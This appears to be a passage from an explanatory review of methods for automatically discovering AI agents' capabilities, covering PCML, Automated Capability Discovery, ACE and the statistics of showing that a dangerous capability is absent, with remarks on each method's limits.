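*Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, introduces PCML, a program that discovers an agent's capabilities and learns a probabilistic model of them. The group applied it to agents controlled by language models. PCML keeps two descriptions of the agent. The pessimistic one makes predictions only for situations PCML has tested, while the optimistic one extends each observed pattern to every situation that hasn't contradicted it. PCML searches for tasks where their predictions differ, gives those tasks to the agent and updates both descriptions.

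An auditor can use the gap between the two descriptions to test whether they are complete. Bramblett and colleagues prove that once the two agree, they match the agent's true capabilities, provided the vocabulary is adequate and every possible outcome has occurred at least once. The auditor can't check the last condition. For example, a side effect that happens once in 1,000 runs has a 90 percent chance of never appearing in 100 runs.

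The learned descriptions revealed some odd behavior. One agent used GPT-4.1-mini to move around a small grid with locked doors and lava. When its task was to go to the northwest quarter, it succeeded 10 percent of the time, and in doing so picked up a key and opened a door that it didn't need. It fetched a blue key from across the grid 80 percent of the time but failed when it started near the key. A simulated robot arm controlled by Llama 3.1 8B put a green block on a yellow one in only about 6 percent of attempts and picked up the whole tower in 40 percent.

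These entries describe side effects and failures as well as successes, which makes them more useful to a safety inspector than a list of skills. On the grid, PCML's predictions had about 60 percent less error than those from random exploration. With the arm, whose behavior was more erratic, the reduction was about 20 percent. PCML tested only goals consisting of a single statement, such as "the agent is in the northwest quarter". A goal that combines two statements, such as being in that quarter without the key, would need its own tests.

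### One language model tests another

Automated Capability Discovery (ACD), the method that Lu and colleagues introduced, needs no list of predicates. One language model, the scientist, invents tests for another, the subject, and the same model can play both roles. Each round works as follows:

1. The scientist sees a sample of earlier tests from an archive, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating "Hello, world!"
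2. It writes a new test as a short program with two tasks, instructions and a scoring rule. For open-ended tasks such as writing a story, the program can ask GPT-4o to judge the answer.
3. The subject attempts the tasks, and the scientist can revise the test several times to fix errors or adjust the difficulty.
4. A novelty filter decides whether to keep the test.
5. The archive records a capability if the subject succeeds in at least three of five attempts, and a failure otherwise.

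The novelty filter uses a network to turn a summary of each test into a vector, so that similar tests lie close together. GPT-4o then compares the new test with its five nearest neighbors and judges whether it is "interestingly new". Like DIAYN's discriminator, the filter is meant to keep the entries distinct, but it relies on a language model to judge which differences are meaningful. A language model would probably reject most of a set of sixteen slightly different knee angles as repeats, even though a discriminator would accept them all as distinct.

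The pass mark is fairly lenient. A subject that solves a task half the time has an even chance of passing, so the list can include unreliable abilities.

### What the tests found

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds cost about $450 and produced 1,330 tests. A clustering program sorted the tests into 25 groups. GPT-4o passed every test in the legal writing group but only 55 percent of those in the advanced mathematics group.

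In one surprising failure, GPT-4o had to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, and it answered 10 instead of 12. The same model solved a long logic puzzle about five houses, but it may have remembered the answer, because one version printed in the paper is almost word for word the famous riddle "Who owns the zebra?"

Lu and colleagues asked people to check the tests and the scores. They considered 92.2 percent of the tests clear and valid. Their verdicts on the answers agreed well with the automatic ones (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement), but less well on very difficult tasks. They also judged that GPT-4o succeeded much less often as the tasks got harder, while the automatic success rate barely changed. The list may therefore exaggerate what the model could do on hard tasks, but the human verdicts are uncertain too, because each person had at most two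 minutes per task.

Some of the examples that Lu and colleagues highlight are doubtful. In one "success", GPT-4o had to describe an object from its front, side and top views. The views suggest a block with a pyramid on top, but GPT-4o described only a pyramid, and gave its height first as 3 units and then as 5. In one "failure", it had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalize each word and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" unchanged, which is correct on a literal reading because the second step had already capitalized "dog".

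These experiments used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3 8B, which date from 2024 and are now several generations old. The models' mistakes are poor evidence about current models, but newer models can fill either role.

### The list changes with the scientist

When Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, the number of tests rose from 1,330 to 2,873, in 46 groups. Many covered topics that GPT-4o had rarely or never raised, such as quantum-inspired biology and languages for alien species. The subject was still GPT-4o, so its abilities hadn't changed.

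Lu and colleagues also repeated a shorter version of the original experiment three times. Each run covered roughly the same topics, which they took as a sign that ACD produces a stable "signature" of a model. Sonnet's tests covered topics that GPT-4o's had left out, so a stable list can still be incomplete, and its gaps may depend more on which tests the scientist model tends to write than on what the subject model can't do. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientist models.

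People can read a list of 1,330 plain-English tests one entry at a time, but finding the important entries is harder. Lu and colleagues asked people to mark surprising results, and the participants marked about 37 percent. A language model's choices didn't match the researchers' judgment, so the researchers selected the examples by hand. ACD can also compile a report that explains each group of tests and summarizes the subject's strengths and weaknesses. Lu and colleagues advise people to review the report and to keep using existing safety tests alongside it.

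Later methods choose their tests more deliberately. *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (2025) has a model guess in words where another model might fail, write questions to check the guess and group the results. It found hundreds of tasks with systematic failures, in areas from forecasting to online harassment. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) has a language model divide a subject area into capabilities. Its program, ACE, then estimates performance across all of them and tests the ones that would add the most information. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) gives its scientist model much the same instructions as ACD does, but develops new models along with the tasks.

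ACE makes better use of a testing budget, but a language model still lists the capabilities. ACE won't test an ability missing from that list, however well it selects among the others.

### Words or vectors

Box surfing in the hide-and-seek game shows how much the choice of predicates matters. Suppose an engineer used the Arizona State method with predicates for "the seeker is on this box" and "this box is at this location". If the recordings included surfing, the program would list moving a box while staying on top of it as a capability, even if the engineer hadn't thought of surfing beforehand. But if the predicates described only the seeker's location, the program couldn't distinguish surfing into the shelter from walking in.

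With ACD, the scientist would have to devise a test that an agent could pass by surfing. It might do so by accident, for example by asking whether a seeker can enter a shelter after the hiders have locked the ramps. Lu and colleagues tested ACD only on single written answers, so it is unknown whether ACD can find such behavior in agents.

Skill discovery doesn't require anyone to describe the skills in words. DIAYN's ant learned to flip onto its back although nobody had defined a flip, and LSD's ant learned six rotations that would have been left out of a list limited to words for places and objects. But these skills had no names, and they belonged to newly trained policies. Querying an agent produces a list in words that describes that agent.

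Neither approach can easily show that an agent lacks an ability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* notes that evaluations readily show that a model can do something but rarely provide rigorous evidence that it can't. The paper treats absence as a statistical claim about how often a behavior occurs. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that a model succeeds at a single dangerous task less than 1 percent of the time, under one set of conditions, an auditor would need 299 independent attempts without a success.

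An engineer could also combine the approaches. The 2023 method from Verma and colleagues takes a list of commands whose meaning the user doesn't know and works out what each one does. "Run skill 7 for 200 steps" is such a command, so the method could in principle write preconditions and effects for skills that DIAYN or METRA had discovered. If a discriminator could tell two skills apart but their written descriptions were identical, the vocabulary would lack a word for the difference, and the engineer could watch both skills to decide whether it needed one. None of these researchers has tried this. Combining the approaches would make the entries easier to read and expose some gaps in the vocabulary, but it couldn't reveal behavior that skill discovery had missed.
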